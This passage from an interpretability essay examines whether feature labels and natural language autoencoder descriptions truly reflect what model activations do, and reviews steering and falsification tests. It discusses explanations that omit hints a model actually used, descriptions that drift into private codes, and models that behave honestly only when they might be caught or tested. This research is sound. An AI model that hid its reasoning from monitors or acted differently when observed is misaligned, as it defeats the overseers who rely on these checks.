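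The language models don't seem to have used this shortcut, and Chen doesn't show that any published ranking is wrong, but training could lead models to use it. On stored texts used for simulation, a small model trained without labels scored 83% as high as when it was trained with them. Chen also cites research in which labels for features from randomly initialised transformers scored almost as well as labels for features from trained ones.

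The labels contain some information. When one model used them to predict activations on ordinary text cut at random points, which removes the clue about where activation peaks, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations, compared with 0.013 when the labels were shuffled between features. Even with the right labels, the predictions account for only about a tenth of the variation in activation, although a better predictor might get more out of the same labels.

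### Active on a topic, or responsible for it

A label can correctly describe when a feature is active but be wrong about what the feature does. For example, a feature that is active on texts about honesty might help a model write about honesty without making the model more honest. Researchers test what a feature does by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations and seeing how the output changes.

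Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering Grids for Sparse-Autoencoder Features*, steered a feature of a small Qwen model. The feature had been labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the texts that activated it most. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At the highest steering strength, it gave none. At half that strength, it wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of the outputs were fully coherent. Steering a similar feature in a Gemma model in the opposite direction produced coherent outputs in the voice of a collective "we".

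This doesn't show that most labels fail this way. A search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent switch. The steering that produced the philosopher also added a vector about a third as long as the activations themselves, which may have put the model in an unnatural state. But Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite earlier studies that found similar problems. One found little causal effect behind even high-confidence labels for neurons, and another found that features rarely score well both on the inputs that activate them and on their effects on outputs. Ladner and Althoff also found that rewording a sentence can change which features are active. A correct label may therefore appear or vanish when only the wording has changed.

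### Testing the words themselves

In May 2026, a team at Anthropic introduced a method in which the wording does affect the score. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation from the original model and writes a short description of it.
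2. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to produce the original activation.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close, while the reconstructor learns to make it closer.

The score is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions capture,

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

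Both copies first learn from Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. That brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Under this test, changing "honesty" to "fear of being caught" would usually change the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this effect to influence Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyming couplet about a hungry rabbit. They edited a description to mention a mouse instead of a rabbit, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

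The descriptions have also helped the team find faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

However, individual claims in the descriptions are often false, and further training didn't reduce the error rate. The team recommends reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by other methods.

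### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score measures the wrong thing, because the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify an activation, not an account of what it does in the model. They imagine describing a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adding that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the state. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would have little effect on the score. Where the added claim does improve the score, it does so by bringing the reconstruction closer to the original activation, whether or not the claim is true.

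They contrast this with an experiment in which a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers thought one internal feature represented Texas. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong account of the feature would probably have failed that test.

A description can also score well by being a private code that only the reconstructor can decode. This happened in some early runs without Claude's summaries, where the text became garbled while the score rose. The summaries, along with a penalty for drifting from their style, have prevented this so far. To look for subtler codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But they think enough optimisation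 would probably produce one.

Paraphrasing can't detect a description that is readable and false, because the paraphrase is false in the same way. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, from a 2026 research training programme, tested this possibility. The researchers trained two autoencoders for a small Qwen model, one in the usual way and the other starting from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. Claude then judged how many claims in the autoencoders' descriptions were true of the text.

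| Starting summaries | Score before reinforcement learning | Score after | True claims before | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberate falsehoods | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two versions ended with almost the same score, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. In the normal version, reinforcement learning raised the score while the share of true claims fell by almost two-thirds, which is a clear case of Goodharting. False descriptions probably scored well because they still usually quoted the last token of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained using only the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with that token, still scored 0.67.

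The pressure did remove some bad content. In another run, every starting summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." It disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space and was the same for every activation. Reconstruction therefore discourages claims that carry no information, but false claims can still carry a lot of information.

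These results come from a small model and a small dataset. Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. In that version, 64% of the claims about themes were correct, though only 24% of those about details were. Its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61, so the score is a poor guide to which autoencoder makes more accurate claims.

Šekrst and Geld also point out that checking descriptions by other methods is hardest where it matters most. Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing less often or about as often as before. This suggests that some state in the model responds to the difference, but that state could represent how artificial the prompt looks rather than a belief about being tested. The method did help an auditing agent discover why a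 misaligned model behaved as it did, but the researchers already knew the answer because they had used a model trained to have that flaw.

All these systems were trained to predict or reconstruct activations, and no one yet seems to have directly shown a system learning to choose labels that mislead people about verified parts.

### Testing a name as a separate claim

One remedy is to treat the label as a separate hypothesis and test it with a control that could refute it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, shows how demanding that control has to be. Models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the models still used the hint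 internally when they explained their answers.

In one model, a direction in the activations predicted very accurately which option the hint had named. Intervening on it affected the explanation more than intervening on a random direction with matching geometry, so it would have been natural to label it "the expert's hint". Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction by the same procedure after scrambling the records of which option each hint had named. This direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Only the remainder,

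effect of the named direction − effect of the scrambled direction,

could count as evidence for the name.

To test the name "honesty", researchers could fit one direction to examples of answers labeled honest or dishonest, fit another after shuffling the labels, and compare their effects. If the effects were about the same, the name would be unsupported, though not necessarily wrong, since the model might represent honesty somewhere else.

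When two properties usually occur together, like "doctor" and "male" in the example from Lee and colleagues, a label can pass this test and still name the wrong one. Separating "honesty" from "fear of being caught" would require questions where the model assigns almost no probability to anyone ever checking its answer. Such questions are hard to write, and confirming that the model assigns so low a probability is even harder.

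Šekrst and Geld propose a related test for natural language autoencoders. Researchers would edit only the claim about what a state does. If the reconstruction stays the same, they would mark the claim as unverified. If it changes, they would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This would take little extra work, because the reconstructor already provides the steering direction.

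### Defining the concept inside the theorem

A name can't mislead anyone about a verified part if the theorem contains its definition. In the network that finds the largest number, people call one direction "size". Let s(n) be the value of the number n along that direction. The theorem could include the condition

s(0) < s(1) < … < s(63),

which takes only 63 comparisons to check. "Size" would then be shorthand for something proved, and renaming the direction "colour" would fool nobody who read the definition.

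Honesty is much harder to define. A theorem about it must include a variable for the model's beliefs, as with the chatbot that Dalrymple and colleagues discussed, and somebody has to justify calling that variable "beliefs". The doubtful name is now in the theorem statement instead of the proof. This is still an improvement, because a definition there is easier to find and criticise than a name scattered through a long proof. But an author who wants a theorem that is easy to prove can choose a weak definition and still call it "honesty".

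### Asking readers to predict new behaviour

The third remedy is to test how well an explanation helps people predict what the model will do next. An accurate label should improve their predictions, and a misleading one should make them worse. The predictions can be checked against the model's actual behavior, so the label's score doesn't depend on whether readers approve of it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this idea to language models' explanations of their own answers. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Another language model then predicts the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is

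(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the explanation has provided 20% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the figure ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations helped on average, but 5% to 15% of them misled all five predicting models into the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men, and its explanation cited a preference for not taking active measures. But it swerved into the men when the men and women in the scenario swapped places.

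The method Mayne and colleagues used would carry over to labels for internal parts, though they didn't test such labels and their readers were language models. Some readers could see a verified explanation with its proposed names, and others the same explanation with names like G0034. Any difference in how well the two groups predict the model's behaviour would be due to the names. An author who knew the questions in advance could still game this test by choosing names that hint at the answers, so the questions would have to stay secret.

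The test is weakest on rare behaviour. If a model is truthful whenever it might be caught, "honesty" and "fear of being caught" lead to the same predictions on every question a tester can check. Readers could make very accurate predictions from the wrong name until the model was in a situation the test left out.

### What is left to translate

Gross hopes that a short enough proof will leave only a problem of translation, and this applies to names too. On AXRP, he suggests solving that problem by teaching people to understand the explanation.

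Teaching people how a part works protects them from persuasion better than giving them a label for it. Someone who can follow how G0034 is computed and what it affects doesn't have to take its name on trust. Researchers could also test every name separately in a short proof, but in a proof with a million named parts, readers would have to rely on whoever chose the names.

But a short proof helps only with concepts that can be defined from quantities in the proof. "Size" is one, because the numbers are the network's inputs. "Honesty" depends on how a model's statements relate to what it takes to be true. The proof about "I don't know" contains nothing about that, so even a one-line version would not settle which of the two names is right.
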